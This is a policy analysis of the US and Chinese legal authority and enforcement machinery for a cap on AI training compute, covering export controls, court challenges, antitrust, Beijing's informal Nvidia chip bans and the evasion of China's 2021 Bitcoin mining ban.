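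The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 came closer to a compute threshold by putting the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP on the export control list. The rule restricted where companies could send those weights but did not stop them from training the models. The Trump administration rescinded it within months.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) is broader in some ways. It lets a president who has declared a national emergency regulate transactions in property in which a foreigner has an interest. The Treasury has used it to restrict the sale of certain cloud services to Russia, so it might also cover access to an AI model. But the threat behind the emergency must come largely from abroad, whereas a compute cap would restrain what American companies do at home. A government lawyer could point to a global race or to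 the companies' foreign shareholders, but that reasoning would let a president regulate almost every large business in the country.

IEEPA also bars the president from restricting "informational materials", an exception Congress wrote to protect the exchange of books, films and similar works. Legion argues that the exception covers Fable 5. The exception is a more serious obstacle to a ban on sharing models than to a cap on training, because an untrained model contains no information to exchange.

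The Supreme Court made IEEPA less promising in February 2026, when it struck down tariffs that Trump had imposed under it. Rasser describes the major questions doctrine as central to that decision. Under this doctrine, courts expect Congress to clearly authorize the executive's use of a power of great economic or political importance. The government would probably fail that test if it claimed that a 1977 sanctions law lets the president limit the size of an American company's AI model. It would answer that courts defer to presidents on national security, but the Court struck down the tariffs even though they also rested on declared emergencies.

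The Defense Production Act of 1950 applies to companies in the United States. It lets the president require them to fill defence orders before others, and allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. In February 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth threatened to use it to make Anthropic supply its models to the military without usage restrictions. That would have been an unusual use of the act, but it still involved making a company supply something, whereas a cap would make companies produce less.

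The allocation power is the most plausible way round this, since a president who can assign chips to some uses can perhaps keep them from others. In April 2020 the government used it to stop exporters shipping scarce masks and gloves abroad, but hospitals at home needed those masks. The act allows general control of a civilian market only where a material is scarce and essential to national defence, and meeting defence needs without such control would seriously disrupt the market. Forbidding a company to use its chips for a large training run would not get more chips to the Pentagon.

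The Defense Production Act is much more useful for a reporting commitment than for a cap, because it lets the government demand information from companies. President Biden relied on it in a 2023 executive order that required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. President Trump later revoked the order. A president who wanted to exchange summaries of large runs with China could try to require these reports again without waiting for Congress.

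If no statute authorizes a compute cap, a president might claim an inherent power to protect the country. President Truman did so in 1952, when he seized most of the nation's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled against him within two months, because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him that power.

### What a company could argue in court

If the Commerce Department sent every large developer a letter forbidding training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP, the developers would first argue that the department lacked the authority to do so. They would have a better chance of winning than a few years ago. Until 2024, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, the Supreme Court told judges to decide for themselves what the statute means.

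They could also object to the procedure. The Administrative Procedure Act generally requires an agency to publish a proposed rule, consider comments and give reasons, and it lets courts strike down "arbitrary and capricious" decisions. Congress exempted export controls from most of these requirements, which helps explain why Lutnick could act by private letter. An agency enforcing a domestic cap would have no such exemption unless Congress granted one. Without one, each reduction in the cap could take a year or more, far too long for the emergency changes in the MIRI draft.

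The free speech argument is harder to assess. A federal appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system regardless. A developer could compare compute to a newspaper's ink, and the Supreme Court struck down a special Minnesota tax on paper and ink in 1983. But that tax singled out the press, and in practice a few large papers. A cap based only on the number of operations, regardless of what a model might output, would have a much better chance of surviving a challenge.

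A cap on training also avoids a problem with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that recent rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating them. Maldonado adds that nobody can recall such a model after its release. A cap applies before there are any weights to publish.

Under the Fifth Amendment, the government must pay for property it takes. A company that obeyed a cap on training would still own working chips and could use them to serve customers, so it would struggle to show that the government had taken anything. If a limit on the number of chips it could own forced it to surrender some, it would have a strong claim to compensation, and the government could owe billions of dollars.

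Inspections raise a Fourth Amendment problem. In 1978 the Supreme Court held that workplace safety inspectors need a warrant when an owner refuses to let them in. Congress addressed this problem by including a warrant procedure in the law that implemented the Chemical Weapons Convention. A compute agreement that sent American and Chinese inspectors into data centres would need a similar procedure.

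Anthropic's dispute with the military shows how one court handled an order against an AI company. Anthropic's terms barred the military from using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans, and it refused to drop either restriction. In February and March 2026, Trump and Hegseth ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, declared the company a supply-chain risk and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it. Anthropic sued, and on 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled in its favour on almost every claim.

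In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism, in breach of the First Amendment, and had penalized it without first giving it a fair process. She also found that Hegseth had exceeded the statute he relied on and acted arbitrarily. The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memorandum, which officials wrote after taking two of the three actions it was meant to justify. A separate, narrower case was still before the appeals court in Washington at the end of August, according to Fortune (2026).

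A well-drafted cap would avoid these weaknesses. Lin accepted that the government deserves deference on national security, but the government lost largely because the record showed officials trying to make an example of a critic. A statute that set the same limit for every developer would be hard to call retaliation. Private letters to individual companies are much more open to that charge. Hegseth publicly celebrated the June export order against Anthropic, and a judge might well have taken that as evidence of a grudge.

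The timing of court orders could matter as much as the final ruling. Lin had temporarily blocked the measures months before she decided the case. A training run can take only a few months, so a developer that won a temporary order against a cap might finish its run before the government won on appeal. Congress could reduce this risk by setting short deadlines for such cases and letting courts order a company to delete the resulting model.

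### Why the companies can't just agree to slow down

Any developer can decide alone to train smaller models, but developers that agree among themselves to a cap could violate the Sherman Act of 1890. The act forbids competitors to agree to restrain trade, and an agreement to produce less, or to delay better products, is close to what Congress meant to prohibit.

Good intentions are a weak defence in antitrust law. In 1978 an association of engineers argued in the Supreme Court that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from cheap and dangerous work. The Court rejected this argument because the Sherman Act does not let competitors decide that competition itself is harmful. AI developers who agreed to stop at 10²⁵ FLOP because larger models might be dangerous would be making a fairly similar argument.

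On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting an AI slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). The claim looks difficult to win because the subscribers have to show that the companies actually agreed on something, and the law generally protects competitors who jointly ask the government to regulate them. But the suit still gives company lawyers a good reason to keep rival executives from meeting.

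Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for talks about safety. OpenAI's Sam Altman said safety work did not have to wait for one. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who responded opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would probably be enough for companies that want to share test results or warn each other about a dangerous flaw. It would reassure companies much less if they wanted to agree on a maximum size for training runs, because private plaintiffs could still sue them.

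The Defense Production Act partly solves the antitrust problem. It gives companies an antitrust defence when they take part in a voluntary agreement that the government sponsors and supervises for national defence. The government used this provision in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies. A voluntary agreement on compute could take the same legal form, but any company could leave it, so it would be a poor way to keep a promise to China. A mandatory cap would largely solve the antitrust problem, because companies would be obeying a limit set by Congress and would not need to agree with each other.

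### Bills and plans

Congress has several proposals for regulating advanced AI, but most concern the release of models. The draft Great American AI Act (GAAIA), which Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte published on 4 June, is the most detailed. Haug Partners' *AI Regulation in Development?* describes it as a discussion draft that the two were still collecting comments on. The table compares it with three other plans. In the table, "CAISI" is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department office that tests AI models.

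| Proposal | What it would require or allow | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Draft GAAIA | published plans for catastrophic risks, incident reports and audits, with rules written by CAISI | mainly before and after release |
| Amodei, June 2026 | government power to block a model that outside assessment finds too dangerous | at release |
| Rasser | an independent agency with 30-day reviews, 72-hour emergency reviews and temporary orders | at release and afterwards |
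| Amodei, November 2026 | risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies and government power to block risky training | from training onwards |

The GAAIA covers developers with more than $500 million in revenue. This threshold is a poor fit for a compute cap because a start-up with rich investors and no customers could train a very large model and fall outside the act. The draft would also stop states from regulating how companies develop models, though states could still regulate how people use them. Its sponsors want to spare companies dozens of different legal regimes. The American Civil Liberties Union objects that developers may build violations of state law into a model during development, when states could not intervene.

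In his June essay, quoted in Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026), Amodei limits the proposed blocking power to four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. He also asks for protection against political favouritism. The Commerce Department sent its letter to his company days later.

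In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei went further and proposed letting the government block dangerous training. He also suggested that a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause, but his plan comes closest to giving the government the authority a cap would need. Under his plan, the government would judge the risk of particular runs, whereas a cap applies even to a run the developer can show is harmless. Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use regulation to protect themselves from competitors.

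Rasser answers the same charge by arguing that the existing system is easier to capture. The June shutdown began when Amazon, which Rasser describes as a competitor of Anthropic, made a private report to a member of the cabinet, and no independent body checked it. The R Street Institute draws a different lesson from the shutdown, warning that any later administration can now use export controls against a company it finds inconvenient without having to demonstrate harm.

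Two bills from the summer of 2026, the AI Kill Switch Act and the Frontier Act, respond more directly to the shutdown. The Center for American Progress calls them early attempts to address some of the problems the shutdown raised. It wants Congress to consider giving the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule the decision. A temporary power suits an emergency such as a newly discovered jailbreak, but a compute cap would need permanent authority because it would have to apply every day the agreement lasted.

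Any of these laws would also need people to enforce it. By Rasser's figures, CAISI has roughly 30 staff and has received about $30 million since 2024, about a tenth of what its British counterpart spends. The Bureau of Industry and Security is much larger and already investigates chip smuggling, so it might be better placed to run a chip register. It has asked Congress to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million.

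## How would an order from Beijing become a limit on a data centre?

Beijing could start enforcing a compute cap without passing a new law. The Communist Party's leaders would make the decision, ministries would pass it down, and officials could be giving companies instructions within days. A compute agreement would probably go through China's formal procedure for concluding treaties, but the outcome of the vote is rarely in doubt. It is much less clear which officials could enforce the cap on which computers, and whether any of them could tell what the computers were doing.

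### The treaty procedure

The State Council, China's cabinet, concludes treaties. Under the constitution, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress (NPC), the national legislature, decides whether to ratify "treaties and important agreements". The president then ratifies whatever the committee has approved. Congyan Cai, in *Chinese Foreign Relations Law* (2017), calls the president's role "more of a rubber stamp".

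A 1990 law, *中华人民共和国缔结条约程序法* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs), lists the agreements that count as important. They include political treaties, border treaties, extradition treaties, agreements that conflict with Chinese law, and any agreement whose parties decide it needs ratification. The State Council can approve lesser agreements itself, and a single ministry can sign one on a matter within its remit.

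A compute cap isn't obviously on that list, but American negotiators could put it there by writing a ratification clause into the text. They might want ratification because the law requires the Standing Committee to publish the treaties it ratifies and lets the State Council decide how to publish the rest. But amendments follow the same procedure as the original agreement, so each reduction in the cap could need another vote in Beijing, as it could in Washington, unless the agreement itself provided for reductions.

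Practice has been looser than the law. Congyan Cai notes that the State Council approved many tax and investment agreements on its own, although they should have counted as important. From October 1987 to December 1990, China concluded and ratified treaties with no procedural law in force.

The State Council added detailed regulations that took effect in January 2023. According to Xinhua's *China rolls out regulations on concluding treaties* (2022), the regulations list ten types of treaty that must go to the Standing Committee. They also require officials to report any treaty involving vital national interests to the Party's Central Committee before concluding it. A treaty capping AI computing power would almost certainly involve such interests, so the Party leadership would have approved it before the legislature saw it.

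The regulations bar local governments from concluding treaties without special authorisation. Hong Kong and Macau have their own legal systems. Under the regulations, according to China Justice Observer's *Administrative Measures for the Conclusion of Treaties (2022)* (2022), the State Council notifies both governments when a treaty concerns diplomacy or defence, or must by its nature cover all of China. Drafters who want a cap to apply to chips in Hong Kong would be wise to say so.

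### Refusal and delay

The Standing Committee has about 170 members and meets roughly every two months. According to NPC Observer's *FAQs*, only one bill has ever failed a vote there, a proposed amendment to the Highway Law, and the committee has shelved four others, most recently in 2017. In NPC procedure a "bill" is any formal request for the legislature to act, so the count may include treaties, in which case the committee has never voted one down. NPC Observer adds that under Xi Jinping the Party has repeatedly told the committee to seek instructions from Party leaders on major issues.

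China can ratify a treaty within a month of signing it. On 30 May 2025 it signed the convention that set up the International Organization for Mediation (IOMed, 2025), and the Standing Committee ratified it on 27 June (NPC Observer, 2025). Beijing had promoted that project itself, and the organization's headquarters are in Hong Kong. The UN High Seas Treaty took more than two years. China signed it in September 2023, and the committee approved it on 28 October 2025, according to Caixin's *China Ratifies U.N. High Seas Treaty* (2025).

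The nuclear test-ban treaty has fared much worse. China signed it on 24 September 1996 and reportedly sent it to the NPC in early 2000, a few months after the US Senate had rejected it. The Arms Control Association wrote at the time that China was not expected to ratify before the United States did. In *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (2010), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs still promised that the government would promote ratification, and after 2018 the Arms Control Association still counted China among eight countries delaying the treaty. If a compute treaty stalled in the Senate, China's leaders could likewise leave it with the Standing Committee for decades, without anyone having to vote against it, and truthfully say they supported it.

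Once China has consented to a treaty, it needs implementing legislation less than the United States does. When no Chinese law covers a new treaty's subject, the State Council has often just sent notices to the departments concerned. A company that objected would find it hard to win in court as Texas did in *Medellín*, because the Party also controls the courts.

### Who gives the orders

Deng Xiaoping, who led China through its economic reforms, said in 1987 that the great advantage of socialism was that central decisions are "promptly implemented without interference from any other quarters". Thirty years later, Congyan Cai thought this explanation of the system still largely applied.

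In practice, the decisions that matter for AI come from Party bodies above the ministries. The fullest recent guide to them is Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a briefing from July 2026. Xi is at the top, and several of his senior colleagues each control part of the machinery:

- Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, has a post on the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission. This Party body supervises the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates online content, data and algorithms.
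- Ding Xuexiang, the executive vice premier, oversees science policy and economic planning. His portfolio includes the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the planning agency that coordinates data-centre construction.
- Zhang Guoqing, another vice premier, oversees the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) and SASAC, the body that supervises the central government's companies.
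- He Lifeng, also a vice premier, runs trade negotiations with the United States and has allies inside the NDRC.

The armed forces answer to the Central Military Commission through a separate channel, so a compute commitment that covered military data centres would also need the Commission's agreement.

Asia Society calls this system "fragmented by design", because Xi has spread the AI portfolio among senior officials. China's negotiators in talks with the United States would probably come from the foreign ministry or the commerce ministry, and neither can give orders to the NDRC, the CAC or the army. Their signature would mean very little unless Xi had already settled the matter with those bodies, in which case it would mean a great deal.

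### The levers over compute

Chinese officials have many tools for influencing who gets computing power and how it is used, but none of these tools was designed to limit training runs.

| Lever | Who uses it | What it reaches | Could it stop a training run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project approval, energy and land | NDRC, provinces and cities | new and enlarged data centres | no, but it could keep clusters small |
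| National computing network | NDRC and its National Data Administration | data centres in the hub regions and others that join | only on capacity rented through the network |
| State ownership | SASAC and the Party's personnel office | the telecom carriers and their clouds | yes, on the carriers' own chips |
| Filing of AI services | CAC | companies that offer AI to the public | no, it applies at release |
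| Informal instructions | any powerful agency | any company that needs official goodwill | yes, if officials know about the run |
| Party committees in companies | the Party | most large companies | they could report it |
| Promotion targets | the Party, level by level | local officials | indirectly |

**Energy and land.** A developer who wants to build a data centre has to register the project with the local planning office, get land from the local government and secure a power supply. Provinces have their own energy targets, so a data centre may have to compete with an aluminium smelter for power. Under the NDRC's 2023 rules, any project that will use at least 5 million kilowatt-hours of electricity a year also needs an energy review. About 570 H100s would use that much, at the roughly one kilowatt per chip implied by Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate for a large data centre. Chinese officials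 therefore already examine nearly every new site where a company could do a very large training run, though a cluster of 16 H100s would be too small to need an energy review. But they do so before construction, and an operator might later replace ordinary servers with AI chips without using more power than the review allowed.

In 2022 Beijing launched a programme called Eastern Data, Western Computing, which steers new data centres towards eight hub regions, including Guizhou, Gansu and Inner Mongolia, where power is cheap. Officials are also connecting computing centres into a national network so that customers elsewhere can rent their spare capacity. Whoever runs such a network can see who is renting how much, which would be very useful to a regulator enforcing a cap. But the planners want to get more use out of the chips, and a company that trains models on its own cluster has little reason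 to join.

The Chinese government controls China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom, and the Party chooses their top executives. An executive who defied a cap on computing power would risk their career as well as a fine. The carriers also rent space and power to private companies, so they could cut off a tenant that broke the cap. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent are not state-owned in this way, and city-owned computing centres answer to their city before Beijing.

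The Cyberspace Administration of China's filing system is the main checkpoint for generative AI. Asia Society says it requires security assessments from developers of large language models. But the rules, in force since August 2023, exempt research and development that a company doesn't offer to the public in China. DeepSeek could train a model far above a cap without filing anything until it wanted to launch the model there. The American export letter to Anthropic had the same gap.

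Chinese officials often instruct companies informally, by calling executives to a meeting or telephoning them to say what they would like to happen. In finance this is called window guidance. The company may get nothing in writing, and so have nothing to challenge. It obeys because the same government grants its licences, approves its share sales and decides whether to investigate it. Other technology companies saw these powers used against Ant Group and its affiliate Alibaba. In November 2020 regulators stopped Ant's stock market debut two days before trading was due to begin, and five months later they fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan.

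Communist Party rules call for a branch in any company with at least three Party members, and the big technology companies have full Party committees. State-backed investors own stakes of about 1%, known as golden shares, in some subsidiaries of ByteDance and Alibaba. The committees and the shares both give the Party a way to hear about a secret training run. But the members of a company's committee are its own employees, who may care a lot about its success.

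Party superiors grade local officials against targets, and the grades affect promotion. Beijing could make compliance with a compute cap one of those targets. For now, a mayor is more likely to get credit for attracting a data centre than for restraining one. Local officials have also often evaded central orders until a campaign from Beijing forced them to comply for a while.

Of the tools listed, only an informal instruction could stop a private company's training run on chips it owns this week. It is also the tool Beijing has used most on AI hardware.

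### Telling companies not to buy Nvidia chips

Since 2025 Beijing has repeatedly told Chinese companies not to buy chips they badly wanted. It published almost none of these instructions, so most of what outsiders know comes from journalists' unnamed sources.

At first the main product was the H20, a weakened chip Nvidia had designed to comply with American export rules. The Financial Times reported in March 2025 that the NDRC had been discouraging companies from using it on energy-efficiency grounds, but they kept buying it. Washington blocked sales in April and allowed them again in July. On 31 July the CAC summoned Nvidia to explain whether the chip had a hidden "back door", which Nvidia denied. In August, Bloomberg reported that officials had sent companies notices discouraging them from using the H20, especially for government work, and had asked some of them why they weren't buying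 Chinese chips. Later that month, Nvidia told some suppliers to stop work on the H20.

In September the Financial Times reported that the CAC had told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip Nvidia had made for China. Several had planned to buy tens of thousands, but they told their suppliers to stop. In November Reuters reported that officials had ordered state-funded data centre projects less than 30% complete to remove their foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them. Officials would decide case by case on projects that were further along.

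In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell China a better chip, the H200, which is roughly as fast as an H100 and has more memory. Reuters reported in mid-January 2026 that Chinese customs officials had been turning the chip away, and at the end of the month that Beijing had approved a first batch. But Jeffrey Kessler, the American export-control chief, told Congress on 14 July that there had been "minimal exports" so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

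By then Beijing was relaxing its position. Officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy some H200s if they said how many they wanted and why, according to *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (The Straits Times, 2026). The total under discussion was below 200,000. *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban* (Zafar, 2026) reports that this was less than half of what the companies had requested. Analysts quoted in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) thought Beijing wanted to ease a shortage of training chips without giving up on self-sufficiency.

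By mid-August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200 chips (Reuters, *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments*, 2026). American licences were thought to allow each company up to 100,000, but most of these had to stay outside the mainland (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). In November, 600,000 H200s were reported stuck in Hong Kong while Beijing pressed companies to buy Chinese chips. Mark (2026), in *600,000 Nvidia H200 chips stranded in Hong Kong*, attributes the figure to a Reuters report of 5 November, but the post is on a financial blog and the figure may be rough.

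If that estimate is roughly right, the instructions held back a great deal of compute. At full speed, 600,000 H200s could reach 10²⁷ FLOP, the highest cap in any of the published proposals, in about three weeks. Private companies wanted the chips and in many cases had American permission to buy them, but they went without because their government told them to. The US government could not easily have made Amazon or Google do the same.

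Chinese suppliers also gained market share. Chan (2026), in testimony to a House committee, cited an estimate that they had 41% of the country's AI chip market in 2025. Before 2023, Nvidia had 90% or more. American export controls probably explain much of that change, since for long periods Nvidia could not legally sell its better chips in China.

Still, a purchase ban is much easier to enforce than a compute cap. Imported chips pass through customs, where officials can count them, but training runs don't pass through any similar checkpoint. Even the small shipments in August were large relative to a cap. With 10,000 H200s, ByteDance could exceed 10²⁵ FLOP in about twelve days at full speed, or perhaps a month in practice.

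The instructions also served an aim Beijing already had, because every order Nvidia lost was a possible order for Huawei. The ban therefore hurt some Chinese companies but helped others, whereas a cap on training would hold back the whole industry without helping Huawei. When the shortage of chips began to hurt AI developers, Beijing loosened the rules, which suggests it would be tempted to loosen a cap too.

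Companies also found a legal way round the ban. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in data centres in South-East Asia, where they could use Nvidia chips. A cap that applied only to compute inside China would not have covered those training runs.

### Authority without expertise

Beijing used several agencies against Nvidia. The Cyberspace Administration of China handled security, the National Development and Reform Commission handled energy, customs handled the border, and the market regulator opened an antitrust case. They could work in parallel because they shared one simple aim. A compute cap would require them to agree on what counts as a training run, share data about those runs and decide who inspects what.

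Asia Society doubts that either government is ready for this kind of work. It describes an "expertise-authority gap" in which the people who know how to test advanced models have little power and those in charge lack that knowledge.

In the United States, the Commerce Department's CAISI has most of the government's testing expertise. It can make recommendations but can't order companies to do anything. It is also politically weak. In April 2026 the White House removed its new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days, and in June officials reportedly told it to stop publishing its evaluations for a time. The National Security Agency and the White House cyber office have far more influence, but they work on cyber operations and defence. The Energy Department is a partial exception, because its nuclear security experts have tested Anthropic's models in a top-secret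 setting since April 2024, though only for nuclear and radiological risks.

The CAC can block a service but specialises in information control. The NDRC has gained influence over AI but isn't a technical agency. Most of the technical expertise is in institutions such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which have no regulatory power. They belong to the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network that Chinese institutions unveiled in February 2025 as a counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. The network doesn't test models, though several members do. Asia Society finds no sign that Chinese testers work as closely with the country's AI companies as CAISI does with American ones.

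Asia Society uses the gap to explain why an earlier dialogue failed. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, but the talks did not continue under the next US president. The briefing attributes this to the choice of delegates, who were generalist diplomats and security officials with no technical agency behind them. That may be part of the reason, but new administrations often drop their predecessors' projects, and one failed dialogue isn't enough to show how much each factor mattered.

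The gap is also less serious for a compute cap than for most other AI agreements. To enforce a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP, a government needs people who can count chips, read electricity meters and check computer logs, whereas a rule against models that can design a pathogen requires people who can test models for that ability. Model evaluators would matter more when the two governments revised the cap, because someone would have to judge how capable a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP had become.

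The most suitable Chinese agency for a cap is probably the NDRC, which Asia Society says is concerned with data centres and industrial policy, not the safety of advanced models. It already knows where the large sites are, but its main job is to get more of them built, and companies don't always give it the information it wants. Its National Data Administration, created in 2023 to build a national market for data, reportedly met resistance when it tried to make an inventory of the data that companies held. Companies might be just as reluctant to declare their chips, particularly smuggled ones.

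### No general AI law yet

China has no general law on AI, only narrower rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic content and generative services, mostly from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). The State Council included an AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but left it out in 2025. On 28 October 2025, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law. Under the article, the state promises to support computing infrastructure and improve the monitoring of risks.

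On 3 November 2026 the NDRC said that China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). Those standards could cover training, which the CAC's filing rules largely do not. A law would take time, because the Standing Committee normally considers a bill at three separate sessions. NPC Observer puts the average time from first review to passage at about ten months, though the committee can pass a bill after a single review in an emergency.

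Beijing could limit compute without waiting for a law, but American officials would have good reason to ask for one. They could compare a published threshold with the number in the agreement and would notice if Beijing changed it, whereas an instruction given by telephone can lapse without anyone abroad finding out.

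## How well do central orders hold in Chinese provinces?

Provinces tend to follow central orders closely only while Beijing keeps checking on them. In 2021 Beijing banned Bitcoin mining nationwide, and much of the industry shut down within weeks. But by October 2025 China probably had more mining capacity than before the ban.

A compute cap would depend on many of the same local officials, some of whom have helped pay for the data centres they would have to police.

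### Why a mayor might ignore Beijing

China has four levels of government below the centre (provinces, cities, counties and townships), which together do about 85% of the country's public spending. This gives Beijing what economists call a principal-agent problem, on an enormous scale. Beijing, the principal, relies on agents such as mayors, who have different aims and know more about what is going on.

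Much of what Beijing knows about a city comes from reports by the city's own officials. Those officials also have many orders to follow, on growth, jobs, debt, energy and public order, and the orders often conflict. A mayor who spares a polluting steel mill may be disobeying the environment ministry to please the economic planners. The mayor will probably move to another post within a few years, before anyone notices the slower kinds of damage.

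When provinces don't comply, the central government usually turns to campaign-style enforcement. A senior leader declares a problem urgent, inspectors arrive from outside, and officials who would normally bargain over an order rush to obey it. The pressure ends when the inspectors leave. For the APEC summit in Beijing in November 2014, officials closed factories and took cars off the road across a wide area. Residents called the clear sky "APEC blue", and the smog returned after the visiting leaders left.

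Campaigns are a sensible way to use scarce inspectors, but people learn to wait them out. Chinese Bitcoin miners had heard threats before, and CNBC reported in December 2021 that some thought the new ban was bravado. They shut down for a few weeks, then resumed mining with a few extra precautions.

### The order to switch off Bitcoin

China's 2021 ban on Bitcoin mining is the closest the country has come to testing a compute cap. Mining machines can't train AI models, but like AI chips they fill racks, draw a lot of power and need cooling. A Bitcoin mine is a building full of computers that guess numbers. Whoever first finds a suitable number adds the next batch of transactions to Bitcoin's public ledger and receives new bitcoins, so miners run as many machines as they can afford to power. The rate of guessing, called the hashrate, is usually given in exahashes per second (EH/s), where one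 exahash is 10¹⁸ guesses.

Local governments had courted cryptocurrency miners with tax breaks and cheap electricity. Inner Mongolia changed course early, saying in March 2021 that it would close its mines by April to meet its own energy targets, according to China Daily's *Inner Mongolia shutters cryptocurrency mining operations* (2021). A State Council committee called for a national crackdown in May, and Sichuan began closing mines in June. In September the NDRC and ten other central bodies issued a notice that banned new mines and told local governments to phase out existing ones. Provinces had overall responsibility, and cities and counties had to carry out the phase-out.

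Beijing also tried to change local officials' incentives. Xinhua's *China to tighten clampdown on virtual currency mining* (2021) reported that, under the notice, superiors would consider whether a local government had blocked new mines when assessing its record on saving energy. Judges began refusing to enforce mining contracts. In 2022 two Shanghai government agencies told data-centre operators to check their own sites and their customers' activities, then sign a pledge not to mine. Operators who broke the pledge faced higher electricity prices and a mark on their public credit record.

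The table shows what happened to mining in China. The figures up to January 2022 come from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a university research centre, and the later ones from Hashrate Index, a data service owned by the mining company Luxor. "About" marks a rounded estimate or a figure calculated from other numbers Cambridge published.

| Date | China's share of world hashrate | China's hashrate |
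|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | 46% | about 70 EH/s |
| June 2021 | 34.3% | about 41 EH/s |
| July and August 2021 | 0% | 0 EH/s |
| September 2021 | 22.29% | 30.47 EH/s |
| January 2022 | 21.11% | about 40 EH/s |
| October 2025 | 14.1% | about 145 EH/s |
| January 2026 | 11.7% | about 125 EH/s |
| April 2026 | 12.0% | about 120 EH/s |
| June 2026 | 12.2% | about 115 EH/s |

(The April 2021 hashrate is the roughest of these. It assumes that the world total was the same as in January.)

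### Why the zero was probably false

Cambridge's researchers got their location data from four mining pools. Most miners join pools, which combine their members' guesses and share out the rewards. The four pools together had about 37% of the world's hashrate, according to Rauchs (2021) in *New data reveals timeline of China’s bitcoin mining exodus*. They worked out their members' locations from internet addresses, so a miner in Sichuan who connected through a proxy server in Germany would have counted as German.

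The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) says many Chinese miners probably hid their location by appearing to mine from other countries. The Centre had been reporting 3.06% of the world's mining in Germany and 1.97% in Ireland, though it knew of no significant mines in either country.

Cambridge's own figures make it very hard to believe that China's hashrate truly fell to zero. The world total rose by 16 EH/s, from about 121 EH/s in August 2021 to about 137 EH/s in September. Over the same month, China's reported hashrate rose from zero to more than 30 EH/s. Even if all of the world's growth had been in China, at least 14 EH/s of the Chinese total would have had to come from a huge number of existing machines, which either moved to China just after it had banned them or had been there all along.

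Cambridge suggests that the miners became confident enough to use proxy servers inside China, which earned them slightly more because the connection is faster. CoinDesk's *China Can't Seem to Stop Bitcoin Mining* (2022) says the miners realised that the crackdown wasn't that scary. CNBC's sources had already estimated in December 2021, when the official figure was still zero, that as much as 20% of the world's miners remained in China.

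But the ban did shut down many machines. Analysts estimate the world's total hashrate from how fast the network finds suitable numbers, so a proxy server can't hide a shutdown. The total dropped to 57 EH/s on 27 June 2021, then rose to 194 EH/s by late December, which Cambridge describes as almost a full recovery to the level before the ban. The fall of about 70% was larger than China's entire reported share in April, so either some of it was noise in a one-day figure or Cambridge had been undercounting China. But it was far too large to be only a measurement error. The biggest mining companies had money and contacts abroad, and they shipped their machines to Kazakhstan, the United States and elsewhere.

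### How a falling share can mean more machines

China's hashrate increased by about 30% between September 2021 and January 2022. Its share of the world total still fell, from 22.29% to 21.11%, because the world total grew faster, from about 137 to 188 EH/s. Mining machines improved very little in those four months, so the increase almost certainly means that more machines were running in China or that more miners had stopped hiding their location.

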